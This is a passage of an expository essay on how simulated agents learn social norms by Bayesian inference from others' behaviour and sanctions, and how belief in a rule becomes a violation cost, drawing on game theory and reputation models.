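and seeing one take a forbidden route multiplies them by 1 − c. With c = 0.99 and four routes, an obedient choice counts for 1.99 if the rule leaves two routes open and 3.97 if it leaves only one. If all four routes obey the rule, the factor is 1 and the newcomer learns nothing. Compliance is thus informative here when a rule rules out many alternatives, much as leaving an apple is informative when the apple is worth a lot.

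In the sanction part, onlookers notice a violation with probability 0.99 and punish a noticed violation with probability 0.99. There is also a 0.01 chance at each step that somebody punishes the traveller for reasons unrelated to a norm. If the rule exists, a violation is visibly punished with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, compared with 0.01 if there is no rule. One punished violation therefore multiplies this part of the odds by about 98, and one unpunished violation divides it by about 50.

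The route and the punishment each change the odds that the rule exists, and the two factors are multiplied together. If only 1 percent of journeys ignore the norms, seeing someone take the forbidden route multiplies the odds by 0.01 and seeing them punished multiplies the odds by 98, so the combined factor is roughly 1. A punished violation then barely changes the newcomer's belief, because with these settings a rare offence and a rare unjustified punishment are about equally likely. If 30 percent of journeys ignore the norms, the same event multiplies the odds by 29. This fits Cranefield and colleagues' finding that raising the share from 1 to 30 percent made the effect of sanctions more pronounced. Sanctions improved the agent's compliance but also led it to rule out some routes that were allowed.

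An unpunished violation is strong evidence against a rule only when enforcement is nearly perfect. If neighbours notice half of all violations and object to half of those, an unpunished violation divides the odds that the rule exists by just 1.3 instead of 50, while a punished one still multiplies them by 26. In most real places, then, an objection should change a newcomer's beliefs much more than the absence of one. In *NormGym*, where sanctions are perfectly reliable, a single sanction is enough to show that some rule exists. Even so, Li and colleagues found that language-model agents made little use of the sanctions that others received.

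A fixed probability of 0.01 for a spiteful shout is also too simple, since some people shout at everyone. If a neighbour shouts at half of all passers-by whatever they do, a shout at an apparent violation only doubles the odds that the rule exists. People seem to take this into account. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) models an observer who infers from a punishment both how wrong the act was and what the punisher cares about. The observer assumes that the punisher weighs their own gain or loss, the harm to the person punished, and whether the response is in proportion to the offence.

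They tested the model on invented societies, so that nobody could know the rules beforehand. In one study, 358 people read about an authority who catches somebody "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of that person's "jats". Participants rated the act as more wrong when the authority punished it. But the effect shrank by nearly half when the story described an authority with no particular concern for justice. Those who already had good reason to think the act harmless changed their view of it less, and thought worse of the authority. In the orchard, a newcomer who hears a shout should likewise revise two beliefs, one about the apples and one about the neighbour. (Sanctions also give people a motive to comply, which is a separate matter from what onlookers learn.)

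### The test on a graph

Cranefield and colleagues tried their method on a random graph of 35 places with seven real norms. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, put the number of candidate norms at 1,932. The learner watched up to 20 journeys with sanctions and then obeyed the 18 or so highest-ranked candidates, whether or not they were more probable than "no norm". Cranefield and colleagues repeated this 50 times and compared the results with two older methods: data mining, which looks for what precedes sanctions, and plan recognition, which looks for places that travellers avoid.

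They scored the learner's behaviour rather than whether it had found the exact rules, because different rules can permit the same routes. Precision is the share of the learner's routes that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant routes that the learner allows itself. The figures below are percentages after 20 journeys, with precision first.

| Journeys that ignore the norms | Bayesian | Data mining | Plan recognition |
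|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.8 / 95.5 | 45.0 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67.4 / 85.1 | 5.0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62.3 / 81.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 56.8 / 74.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The learner can still find the rules in the last row because, as Cranefield and Dhiman clarify, these travellers ignore the norms rather than always breaking them, so they comply by accident on many journeys. With c = 0, the plan part of the update is always 1, so the learner's only evidence in that row is who was punished and who wasn't.

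The Bayesian method is clearly the best of the three, but its absolute performance is less impressive. At the 1 percent rate, precision was already 62.6 after a single journey and barely rose, while recall rose from 43 to 95.5. The learner mostly learned what it didn't need to avoid, and about a third of its routes still broke a real norm.

Cranefield and colleagues say the older methods collapsed because they inferred so many more norms that nearly everything was forbidden. That fits plan recognition, which ended up with 25 to 27 norms. It doesn't fit data mining, which ended up with 8 to 17, fewer than the Bayesian learner obeyed, so it must have chosen worse ones. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favours the Bayesian method because they wrote the real norms in their own temporal language, and the older methods may not have been able to express some of them.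 Scoring behaviour reduces this unfairness, but a method that can't express a rule may still have trouble behaving as the rule requires.

These methods all need a list of candidate rules. Cranefield and Dhiman instead search a grammar that can generate infinitely many rules. Their program starts from a random rule, rewrites a random part of it, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how well it explains the observations and how simple it is. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) search. On the same graph test at the 1 percent rate, it scored 67.8 for precision and 89.9 for recall, close to the older program. At the 30 percent rate, it scored somewhat lower than the older program on both measures.

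The grammar also avoids some of the redundancy of one-at-a-time updating. It gives "no norm" a prior of 0.5 and assigns lower priors to longer rules. A rule with a superfluous clause explains the observations as well as the same rule without it, so the shorter rule is more probable because its prior is higher.

Cranefield and Dhiman also simulated a robot arm that sorts blocks into zones under a hidden rule. As long as no more than a quarter of its runs ignored the rule, the search ranked that rule or an equivalent one as most probable. When more runs ignored it, the search sometimes ranked "no norm" higher, because the rule no longer explained much of the arm's behavior. Separate searches also did not converge on the same distribution, so the method was better at finding a good rule than at estimating its probability. That is a drawback for an agent that has to weight its violation costs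 by p.

### When the others are guessing too

Oldenburg and Tan's likelihoods assume that everyone else knows the local rules. Suppose instead that ten people walk past a neighbour's apple. The first doesn't like apples, and the other nine leave it only because the person in front did. With an assumed cost of 5, the newcomer multiplies the odds of a rule by 3.65 for each person and becomes more than 99.99 percent sure of it. Only the first person provided any evidence, so the newcomer should be just 16 percent sure.

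Economists have studied this mistake outside of norms. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, consider people who guess one after another which of two states the world is in. Each person has a private clue and sees some earlier guesses, but wrongly assumes that each of those guesses reflects only the guesser's own clue. The first few people have far too much influence, and on almost all networks the group can end up convinced of the wrong answer. More links make a wrong consensus more likely because people have more chances to count the same clue twice.

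In one experiment, people guessed one after another in sequences of 40. Each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75 percent chance in dense ones. Among the last eight people in each sequence, those in sparse networks guessed correctly 12.6 percent more often than people who saw nobody else's guess. In dense networks, the gain was only 5.7 percent. If the result carries over to rules, a newcomer should trust a crowd less when everyone in it can watch everyone else than when people often can't see one another.

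Other people's ignorance can also make the newcomer doubt a real rule. When a visitor who has never heard of the rule takes an apple, the newcomer assumes that the visitor knows the rules and divides the odds that this rule exists by 41. A few such visitors can keep the newcomer from detecting a rule that every resident follows.

Oldenburg and Tan concede that others may be uncertain about the rules and may act on their own guesses. They still treat the rules as common knowledge because a newcomer can then infer the rules directly. Without this assumption, the newcomer would have the much harder task of inferring what each person believes about the rules, which depends on what that person has seen and what they think the others believe, and so on. The assumption is also nearly true in a settled community with one new arrival.

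Oldenburg and Tan's definition of a norm provides a further defence. In Dasaratha and He's model, the group can be wrong because the state of the world doesn't depend on anyone's guess, whereas whether a rule is in force depends on what people do. If ten newcomers convince themselves to leave neighbours' apples alone, and keep doing so, the rule meets the definition's truth condition, and the 99.99 percent probability that seemed unjustified becomes about right. Shared normativity can therefore create the agreement it presupposes, but it can't ensure that the rule is worth having, since a group can settle on a silly rule as easily as a useful one.

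A newcomer can guard against being misled by ignorant visitors with only a few more observations. If it assumes that half of the walkers know the rule and the rest act as if there were none, then with a violation cost of 5 it needs seven abstentions instead of five to reach a probability of 0.95 for the rule, but a violation only halves the odds instead of dividing them by 41. Copying is harder to correct for, because the newcomer would have to keep track of who could see whom. If it can't do that, it learns more from two people in opposite corners of the orchard than from ten in a line.

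## How does belief in a rule become a cost of breaking it?

The newcomer now has a probability for each rule, but a probability alone gives it no reason to leave an apple on the tree. Someone who is 97 percent sure that a rule exists, and doesn't mind breaking rules, will eat the apple anyway. Oldenburg and Tan therefore give each agent a violation cost for every rule, and subtract these costs from its reward according to how strongly it believes in the rules. Without the subscripts that mark which agent is meant, their equation 2 is

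$$R'(h) = R(s, a, s') - \sum_{N} P(N \mid h) \sum_{\nu \in N} C(\nu)\,\nu(h).$$

R is the agent's ordinary reward for its latest action a, which took the orchard from state s to state s′, and h is the history up to and including that action. For each set of rules N, the inner sum adds up the costs of the rules in that set that the agent has broken; rules it has kept add nothing, because ν is 0 for them. The outer sum weights each total by the probability that N is the set in force. The result, R′, is the norm-augmented reward.

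### From sets of rules to single rules

Taken literally, the equation requires a sum over 3 × 10²⁰ sets. But the order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the newcomer can go through the rules one by one and collect all the sets that contain each rule:

$$\sum_{N} P(N \mid h) \sum_{\nu \in N} C(\nu)\,\nu(h) = \sum_{\nu} C(\nu)\,\nu(h) \sum_{N \ni \nu} P(N \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} p_\nu\, C(\nu)\,\nu(h).$$

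The marginal probability of ν, p, is the total probability of the sets that contain ν. Each broken rule therefore has a cost of p·C, and the newcomer needs at most 68 probabilities.

The earlier example of five apples left in a neighbour's thin patch shows that both routes give the same answer. The exact calculation gave a probability of 0.48 that only the ownership rule holds, 0.48 that only the thin-patch rule holds, and 0.03 that both do. Taking an apple there breaks every rule that holds, at a cost of 5 each. Summing over the sets of rules gives an expected cost of 0.48 × 5 + 0.48 × 5 + 0.03 × 10 = 5.1. Summing over the individual rules gives 0.51 × 5 for each, which is also 5.1 in total. The total would be the same if each rule still had a probability of 0.51 but the two were independent, and so held together about a quarter of the time. The newcomer therefore needs the right marginal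 probability for each rule, but doesn't have to know which rules go together. The mean-field approximation put each marginal at 0.97, which would raise the expected cost to 9.7.

This simplification works because the cost of an act that breaks two rules is the sum of the costs of breaking each one. If a wrong act instead counted once, however many rules it broke, the expected cost would be 5 times the probability that at least one rule holds. That is 4.95 in the example but would be 3.8 if the rules were independent, so marginal probabilities would no longer be enough to calculate the cost. People's motives often don't add up this way. For example, someone who crosses a neighbour's land to clean a filthy river probably feels less bad about trespassing than a thief does.

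Because the costs of breaking each rule are added together, the total also depends on how finely the designer divides the list of candidate rules. Oldenburg and Tan's list has separate rules against taking an apple with fewer than one, two, three, and so on up to eight other apples around it, plus a version of each for other people's land. Taking a lone apple from a neighbour would break about twenty of the 31 prohibitions. At the starting probability of 0.05 and a violation cost of 1, breaking twenty rules has a total cost of 1, which equals the value of the apple, so a newcomer would hesitate to take it even before seeing how anyone else behaves.

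The simulated agents avoid this problem because they use thresholding or sampling instead of weighting costs by p. Oldenburg and Tan introduce these methods because averaging over all sets of norms is difficult, but averaging the violation costs of a single act isn't difficult when costs are additive.

### When is the apple worth it?

Let g be what the newcomer gains from an act that may break a rule, compared with the best thing it could do without any such risk. Violating is then worth g − p·C and complying is worth 0, so the newcomer violates when

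$$g > p\,C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{g}{C}.$$

If C is smaller than g, even certainty doesn't stop it.

The gain g from breaking the rule depends on the newcomer's alternatives. A neighbour's apple is worth 1 to a newcomer who would otherwise go hungry. But if the newcomer only wants one apple and can pick its own a step later, the discount of 0.9 makes that apple worth 0.9 now, so g is only 0.1. With C = 1, the 0.14 probability it gave the rule after watching one walker is enough to stop it from taking the neighbour's apple.

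Oldenburg and Tan describe their learner's violation cost as high, but they list the cost of breaking a prohibition as 1, the same as the value of an apple. For a hungry newcomer with g = 1 and C = 1, the break-even probability is 1. If only the ownership rule were at stake, an agent that followed equation 2 exactly would take the apple unless it was certain of the rule. The cost is high enough in the simulations only because a learner that uses thresholding treats a rule as certain once its probability reaches 0.95.

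| Belief p | Cost C | p·C | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 1 | Gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | takes it | takes it | takes it |
| 0.14 | 5 | 0.70 | leaves it | takes it | takes it |
| 0.19 | 5 | 0.95 | leaves it | takes it | takes it |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | leaves it | takes it | takes it |
| 0.59 | 5 | 2.95 | leaves it | leaves it | takes it |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | leaves it | leaves it | leaves it |

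Two of these newcomers have a p·C of 0.95. One doubts the rule but cares a lot about rules, while the other is nearly sure of it but cares little. They make the same choice at every gain, so an observer can infer the product of p and C from their choices, but neither number separately. For example, a farmer who sees a stranger take an apple can't tell whether the stranger doesn't know the rule or doesn't care about breaking it.

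New evidence would make the two act differently. Suppose both see another walker leave an apple, which triples the odds they give the rule. The doubter's probability for the rule rises from 0.19 to 0.41, so its cost of breaking the rule rises from 0.95 to 2.07 and it now leaves an apple worth 1. The other's probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.98, and it still takes the apple.

Asking a resident about the rule would also be worth more to the doubter than to the other newcomer. Without asking, the doubter takes the apple and expects a net gain of 0.05. If it could ask first, it would take the apple only if there were no rule, which has a probability of 0.81. Its expected gain would rise to 0.81, so the answer is worth 0.76 of an apple to it. The answer is worth nothing to the other newcomer, because with a violation cost of 1 it has no reason to leave the apple even if the resident confirms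 the rule.

### A cost of doing wrong or a cost of believing it?

Oldenburg and Tan call the amount they subtract the expected cost of norm violation, which suggests a loss that occurs only if the rule is real. A newcomer with p = 0.19 and C = 5 who takes the apple would then lose either 5 or nothing. But they also define C as an agent's intrinsic motivation to comply with norms it believes to be true, which suggests that the belief itself produces discomfort. In that case the newcomer loses 0.95 for certain, because it suspects that it is doing wrong.

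If the newcomer cares only about averages, an expected cost and a discomfort of the same size lead to the same behaviour in a single choice with a fixed belief. A newcomer that dislikes risk would leave the apple more often if the cost were uncertain, because it would rather lose 0.95 for sure than take a 19 percent chance of losing 5.

The difference is larger when the newcomer can change its belief without changing the rule. Say it is 95 percent sure of the rule, C is 5, and somebody offers it a pill that would lower its belief to 10 percent. If the cost is discomfort, the newcomer should take the pill, because it could then eat the apple with a discomfort of only 0.5 and come out ahead by 0.5. If the cost depends on whether the rule is real, it should refuse, because the pill would lead it to eat the apple, which it now expects would leave it worse off by 3.75. People can do something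 similar without a pill, for instance by spending their time with friends who insist that nobody minds.

Honest information, by contrast, leaves average discomfort unchanged when discomfort is proportional to p, as in equation 2. Suppose the newcomer with p = 0.19 has already eaten the apple when a resident comes by. Asking about the rule gives a 19 percent chance of a discomfort of 5 and an 81 percent chance of none. The average is 0.95, which is what the newcomer already feels, so staying ignorant gains nothing on average. If discomfort grew with the square of p instead, the newcomer would now feel only 0.18, less than the average of 0.95 after asking, and would have a good reason to avoid the resident.

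Economists study discomfort of this kind in psychological game theory, which Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti pioneered in 1989. In an ordinary game, a player's utility depends only on what happens. In a psychological game, it also depends on beliefs, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) explain in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*. If C is a loss that occurs only when the rule is in force, equation 2 describes an ordinary game, because whether the rule is in force depends on how often everybody complied over the whole episode. If C is discomfort, the game is psychological and needs a later version of the theory, because the original did not let utility depend on updated beliefs, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) note in *Guilt in Games*. In slides on the same work, Battigalli and Dufwenberg list avoiding anxiety among the behaviours that such utilities help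 explain.

The discomfort interpretation fits the rest of the model better. If C applied only to rules that are really in force, a thief could escape it by stealing often enough. In the earlier example, where a rule could stay in force despite 60 violations, an agent that committed 61 would by itself make the rule false and incur no C for any of them. Discomfort depends on what the agent believes at the time of each act, so later violations don't cancel it.

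### What the other person expects

The newcomer's own belief about the rule is not the only belief that could matter. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a traveller who takes a taxi from the airport with an amount of money M and gives a tip t. Her utility is

$$(M - t) - \theta\,\max\{\tau - t,\, 0\},$$

where τ (tau) is the tip that the driver expects and θ (theta) is her sensitivity to guilt. Each unit she holds back below τ saves her one unit of money but costs her θ units of guilt. If θ is above 1, she tips exactly what she thinks he expects. The belief that counts is the driver's, about what he will get, and she can only guess it.

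This formula doesn't depend on a rule. If one neighbour in the orchard has been robbed before and expects to lose his apple today, a newcomer who cares only about disappointing people can take it without guilt, even though everyone else keeps the rule. Under equation 2, the newcomer would still lose p·C. The difference is reversed if the neighbour wrongly expects passers-by to bring him apples, because the newcomer would then feel guilty for bringing none, although no rule requires it.

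Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Guilt in Games* extends the idea to several people and distinguishes two kinds of guilt. With simple guilt, a player dislikes causing a disappointment that a different choice would have avoided. With guilt from blame, a player dislikes others concluding that it meant to let them down. In one example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob can each steal it. If θ is 1.5, simple guilt costs a lone thief $3, so neither steals. If they only mind being blamed, at least one of them can gain by stealing. Cleo sees only that her money has gone, so there is at least one of them whom she suspects with a probability of no more than one half. The blame then costs that person at most $1.50, less than the $2 gained.

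The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposed a utility in 2006 that includes both a rule and the harm done by breaking it. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, write it as follows, apart from one letter changed here to avoid a clash:

$$U_i(s) = \pi_i(s) - k_i \max_{s_{-j} \in L_{-j}}\, \max_{m \neq j}\, \{\pi_m(r_j(s_{-j}), s_{-j}) - \pi_m(s),\, 0\}.$$

Here s is what everyone does, π is a player's material payoff, and k is player i's sensitivity to the norm. Player j is the violator, L is the set of situations where the norm applies, and r is what the norm requires of j given what the others do in one of those situations. The subtracted term is k times the largest loss that any one norm-follower suffers from the violation. Stealing an apple from each of two neighbours is therefore no worse than stealing from one. Breaking a silly rule also costs nothing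 if nobody loses by it, whereas in equation 2 breaking a ban on moving while facing east can cost as much as breaking a ban on theft. In Bicchieri's formula, player i can also lose utility when someone else is the violator.

The formula contains no probability because Bicchieri makes beliefs a condition for using it. Player i must believe that enough others conform and that enough others think i ought to conform. Only the first belief resembles p as Oldenburg and Tan define it. If a newcomer saw everyone walk around a puddle but knew that nobody cared, its p would be high, but walking around the puddle would not be a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

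Bicchieri and Sontuoso also describe a version with probabilities, which works with disappointed expectations:

$$u_i = m_i - k_i\, d_i \Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \max\{0,\, E_{\rho_i}[m_j] - m_j\}\Bigr).$$

The m's are material payoffs. The switch d is 1 if player i believes that all the others will follow some rule, and 0 otherwise. The probabilities ρ (rho) describe which actions player i thinks might be appropriate, and they determine what player i thinks the others expect to get. (The 1 makes no difference to the choice, because player i loses it whatever it does.)

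Suppose the newcomer finds four apples beside a neighbour. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rule that finders share equally and 0.4 to a rule that finders keep everything. Under this formula, it assumes the neighbour expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 apples. With k = 2, and leaving out the constant, giving nothing is worth 1.6, giving one apple is worth 2.6 and giving two is worth 2. So the newcomer gives one, which follows neither rule. Under equation 2 it would give two or none, because giving one breaks the sharing rule just as much as giving none. The compromise depends on the newcomer assuming that the neighbour shares its uncertainty. If the neighbour knows the rule, he expects either two apples or none. Giving one is then worth only 1.8, and giving two is best.

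Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, use the group's judgement instead of any one person's belief. Their utility for an action a is

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma\, A(a),$$

where V is the value of the money, γ (gamma) is how much the person cares about norms, and A runs from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. (They write A as N.) They measure A by asking people to rate actions and rewarding them for matching other people's ratings, so that raters report what they think the group believes rather than their own opinions. The scale has degrees, unlike Oldenburg and Tan's ν. Being five minutes late to meet friends at a bar can be less inappropriate than being five minutes late for a funeral.

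The formula treats A as known, which again makes it hard to separate people's doubt about what the group thinks from how much they care about acting appropriately. Krupka and Weber estimate that people give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately. If those people were sure what the group thought, $5 is the full value they place on acting appropriately. If they were only 80 percent sure, and discounted the cost as equation 2 does, the full value would be $6.25.

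### When others impose the cost

Other people can also make a violation costly by punishing it. Suppose onlookers punish only breaches of real rules, that they catch and punish such a breach with probability q, and that the punishment costs the violator S. The newcomer then violates when

$$g > p\,(C + q\,S).$$

When nobody is watching, q is 0, so only C is left. If an agent's belief stays the same, comparing its behavior in private and in public shows how much of its restraint comes from C.

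Oldenburg and Tan point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. In the formula, the evidence changes p and the motive is q·S. Because these multiply, their combined effect can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a newcomer with p = 0.14 and C = 1 is next to an apple worth 1. If it sees someone else punished, and this multiplies the odds of the rule by 29 as in an earlier example, p rises to 0.83. Its expected loss is then 0.83, so it still takes the apple. If p stays at 0.14 but the newcomer expects to be shouted at half the time (q = 0.5, S = 2), its expected loss is only 0.28. With both changes the loss is 1.65, and it leaves the apple.

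So far q has been a fixed number, but it may depend on how many people obey. *On Social Sanctions and Beliefs* (Garcia and Wei, 2013) studies managers of firms that must meet a pollution standard. Complying costs money, while violators lose reputation. The loss is 1 − v, where v is the share of firms in violation, so violators lose more reputation when violations are rare. If everyone can see who complies, the threat of this loss can keep all the firms compliant, although it is also stable for all of them to violate.

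They then suppose that society sees only imperfect signs of violation and uses Bayes' rule to judge each firm. A compliant firm can show a sign of violation and lose reputation too, so a manager cares about how much more reputation a violator loses on average than a complier. The table gives that difference for signs that are right 90 percent of the time, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Share of firms in violation | Extra loss when everyone sees who complies | Extra loss with imperfect signs |
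|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

When only 1 percent of firms are in violation, more than nine in ten signs of violation are false alarms, so people hardly blame a firm that shows one. When every firm obeys, nobody suspects anyone and the extra loss is zero. The first violator would have almost nothing to fear, so a norm that depends on reputation alone can't keep every firm compliant in these conditions. The extra loss is also zero when every firm violates, because violation is then no longer a disgrace.

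An intrinsic cost works in the opposite way. The more people the newcomer sees complying, the higher its p and the more it loses by taking an apple, whether or not anybody is looking. Garcia and Wei distinguish such moral sanctions, which people impose on themselves, from social ones. Both may depend on what others do, but only social sanctions depend on others being able to see the act. (Oldenburg and Tan's agents see everything that everyone does, so the middle column of the table would apply to them.)

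The result also requires onlookers to account for how rare violations are. The published version, *On social norms and beliefs* (Garcia and Wei, 2021), also considers a society that gives too much weight to the signs. In the extreme case, where onlookers start by thinking every firm equally likely to comply or violate, the extra loss in the first row of the table would be 0.63 instead of 0.07. Giving the signs too much weight would be unfair to compliant firms, but it would deter violations much better.

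### Does the cost explain why anyone obeys?

Equation 2 can look circular as an explanation of obedience, because the newcomer leaves the apple to avoid a cost, C, that Oldenburg and Tan assigned. One might object that a theory of norms should explain where the motive to obey comes from. Krupka and Weber also assume this motive, but openly. They start from the premise that people care about following norms and then measure how much.

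Oldenburg and Tan reply that learning what the rules are and wanting to follow them are separate questions, and that their experiments are about learning. They add that motivation matters less for machines, because designers can often build in the wish to comply. Where designers can't, the same model can include sanctions, so an agent with no violation cost of its own could learn to expect punishment and comply for that reason.

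This reply works for the newcomer's own motives, since a newcomer with C = 0 could watch the same walkers, reach the same p and then eat the apple. The two questions are harder to separate for the people it watches. The newcomer learns from their restraint only because it assumes that breaking a rule has a cost for them. It doesn't need to know whether that cost comes from conscience or from fear of a shout, because only the size of the cost affects the likelihood.

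The reply is weaker on whether norms last. Oldenburg and Tan note that if everyone believes strongly enough in a set of norms, high enough violation costs guarantee that the set is stable, but that stability then comes from the designer's choice of costs. High costs can also preserve bad rules, and they think intrinsic costs probably helped useless norms emerge in their simulations.

A very high cost would also keep a newcomer that followed equation 2 from moving until it had seen enough of the others walk about. With C = 100, a rule needs a probability just above 1 percent to keep the newcomer from taking an apple worth 1, and every candidate rule starts at 5 percent. Four of the candidates forbid moving while facing north, east, south or west, so any step would cost it at least 5 apples.

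## What should an agent do when it is only partly sure?

The agents in Oldenburg and Tan's experiments never freeze like this, because none of them scales the cost of breaking a rule with its belief in that rule, as equation 2 does. The experiments use two shortcuts, thresholding and sampling. Both turn an uncertain belief into a yes or no, and the agent then plans as if it were certain.

### Planning around rules and planning to meet them

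Once the newcomer has decided which rules to treat as real, prohibitions are easy to plan around, because whether a move breaks one depends only on the move and its immediate result. The newcomer subtracts the penalty C from the reward of each forbidden move and plans as usual. Every two steps, it simulates up to 20 steps ahead. Oldenburg and Tan call this reward-oriented planning. It leaves out obligations, so a cleaner beside a river that is 29 percent dirty ignores the duty that is about to arise.

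Once the dirt passes 30 percent, the cleaner switches to obligation-oriented planning, in which apples no longer count and a clean river is worth 1. Every action still costs 0.01, and breaking a prohibition on the way still costs 1. (Oldenburg and Tan's formula for this mode adds the prohibition costs, whereas equation 2 subtracts them, so the formula works only if the costs are negative.) If another obligation arises in the meantime, it joins a queue, and the cleaner handles obligations in the order they arose.

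Under these settings, the reward for meeting an obligation is no larger than the penalty for breaking a prohibition, so a cleaner will walk around a neighbour's apple even if the detour makes it miss its deadline. The deadline isn't part of the reward. The cleaner hurries only because each extra action subtracts 0.01 and later rewards are discounted. Equation 2 would also penalize the cleaner for neglecting its duty, but the simulated agents get a bonus for doing it instead.

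The queue can make an agent miss a deadline it could have met. Suppose a duty arises at step 100, takes 15 steps and is due by step 120. A second duty arises at step 102, takes two steps and is due by step 112. An agent that follows the queue finishes the first at step 115 and the second at step 117, which is five steps late. If it had interrupted the first duty to do the second, it would have met both deadlines.

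*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes a planner that weighs norms against each other by violation cost instead of handling them in a fixed order. But its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms, and someone has to supply the norms and their weights beforehand. A fixed order is crude, but it lets an agent plan for one obligation at a time.

### Three ways to act on a belief

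An agent that minimises expected cost charges itself p·C for a violation, so it complies once p reaches the break-even value g/C. An agent that uses thresholding complies with a rule once its probability reaches θ (theta), here 0.95, and ignores it below that level. An agent that uses sampling draws a set of rules from its posterior, complies with that set for K steps, and then draws again. The share of occasions on which each agent complies is therefore

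$$\text{expected cost: } \mathbf{1}[\,p \ge g/C\,], \qquad \text{thresholding: } \mathbf{1}[\,p \ge \theta\,], \qquad \text{sampling: } p,$$

where the bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Oldenburg and Tan used thresholding when one newcomer learned from experienced agents. They used sampling when generations of agents replaced one another (K = 10) and when a group started without any rules (K = 15). They report no experiment in which an agent minimised expected cost.

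The table shows what each agent does about a neighbour's apple when an apple is worth 1 and the violation cost is 1. Taking the neighbour's apple gains the newcomer only 0.1 if it can pick its own a step later.

| Belief p | Expected cost, gain of 0.1 | Expected cost, gain of 1 | Thresholding, either gain | Sampling, either gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | takes it | takes it | takes it | leaves it in 5% of periods |
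| 0.14 | leaves it | takes it | takes it | leaves it in 14% |
| 0.59 | leaves it | takes it | takes it | leaves it in 59% |
| 0.95 | leaves it | takes it | leaves it | leaves it in 95% |
| 1 | leaves it | leaves it | leaves it | always leaves it |

At p = 0.95, the hungry expected-cost agent still takes the apple, for a net gain of 0.05, and the threshold agent leaves it. But the threshold agent's planner subtracts the full cost of 1 from an apple worth 1, so taking the apple is worth exactly as much as leaving it. Oldenburg and Tan don't say how the planner breaks such ties, though their released code may show it. If the apple were worth 3, the planner would take it even at p = 1. So an agent that follows thresholding as they define it complies "whatever the temptation", but their planner complies only while C is at least as large as g.

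Oldenburg and Tan suggest that thresholding may suit situations where violations are costly enough. That seems right if the alternative is sampling, since an agent that samples will occasionally break even a near-certain rule. But a threshold of 0.95 is far too high for costly violations. It gives the same answer as expected cost only if C is about 1.05 times g. If C is 5 and the apple is worth 1, the newcomer should comply once p reaches 0.2. An agent using the 0.95 threshold would still take the apple at p = 0.94, for an expected net loss of 3.7.

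The high threshold does protect a newcomer. All 68 candidates start at a probability of 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores them and can walk about and eat while it learns, however large C is.

Sampling gives less protection at the start. A newcomer's first draw contains 3.4 rules on average, most of them probably not in force. About twenty possible prohibitions cover a lone apple on a neighbour's land, and the chance of drawing at least one of them is 64 percent. The agent follows each rule in a share of periods equal to that rule's probability, but it leaves the apple far more often than any single rule's probability would suggest.

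With prohibitions, the newcomer could subtract p·C for each rule and use neither shortcut. Obligations are harder to treat this way, because a cleaner who is 60 percent sure it should go to the river must still either go or stay. A planner with two separate modes needs a yes or no before it can choose between them.

One might still object that expected cost makes compliance depend on temptation. A neighbour would not want a newcomer that left his apples alone only when it wasn't hungry. But most people would excuse someone who trampled through the orchard to reach a drowning child, and a threshold agent can't make that exception unless the planner's numbers happen to allow it. In equation 2, hunger and an emergency both just increase g. *PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated people, handles the problem by separating benefit from justification. The agent scores how strongly others expect compliance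 and how much it would gain from a violation. Urgency and impatience both raise the second score. The agent then judges whether the violation is legitimate, and one of the three criteria is whether it is the minimum action needed.

### Trying out a rule

Oldenburg and Tan describe sampling as a form of "norm exploration". The method is also called Thompson sampling, after Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a gambler who must choose among slot machine levers without knowing how often each one pays.

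In their example, the gambler has pulled two levers a thousand times each and knows that the first pays about 60 percent of the time and the second about 40 percent. A third lever has had only five pulls, and the gambler's best guess for it is 40 percent. A gambler who always pulls the lever with the highest estimated payout rate will probably never try the third one again. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible payout rate for each lever from the gambler's beliefs and pulls the lever with the highest draw. It chooses the first lever 82 percent of the time, the third 18 percent and the second almost never, so the gambler experiments only where the result might change which lever looks best.

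This justification doesn't carry over neatly to the orchard. A gambler has to pull a lever to find out what it pays, but a newcomer learns nothing extra by leaving an apple alone. Taking the apple teaches it nothing extra either, because Oldenburg and Tan's experiments have no sanctions. The newcomer learns by watching others, which it can do whatever rules it follows itself. Russo and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling is a poor fit for problems that need little active exploration.

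When everyone is learning, trying out a rule works more like proposing it than testing for it, because the trial may bring the rule into force. If three newcomers share an orchard without rules and one of them leaves a neighbour's apple for a while, the other two count that as evidence of a rule and become more likely to draw the rule and comply. The first then counts their compliance as further evidence.

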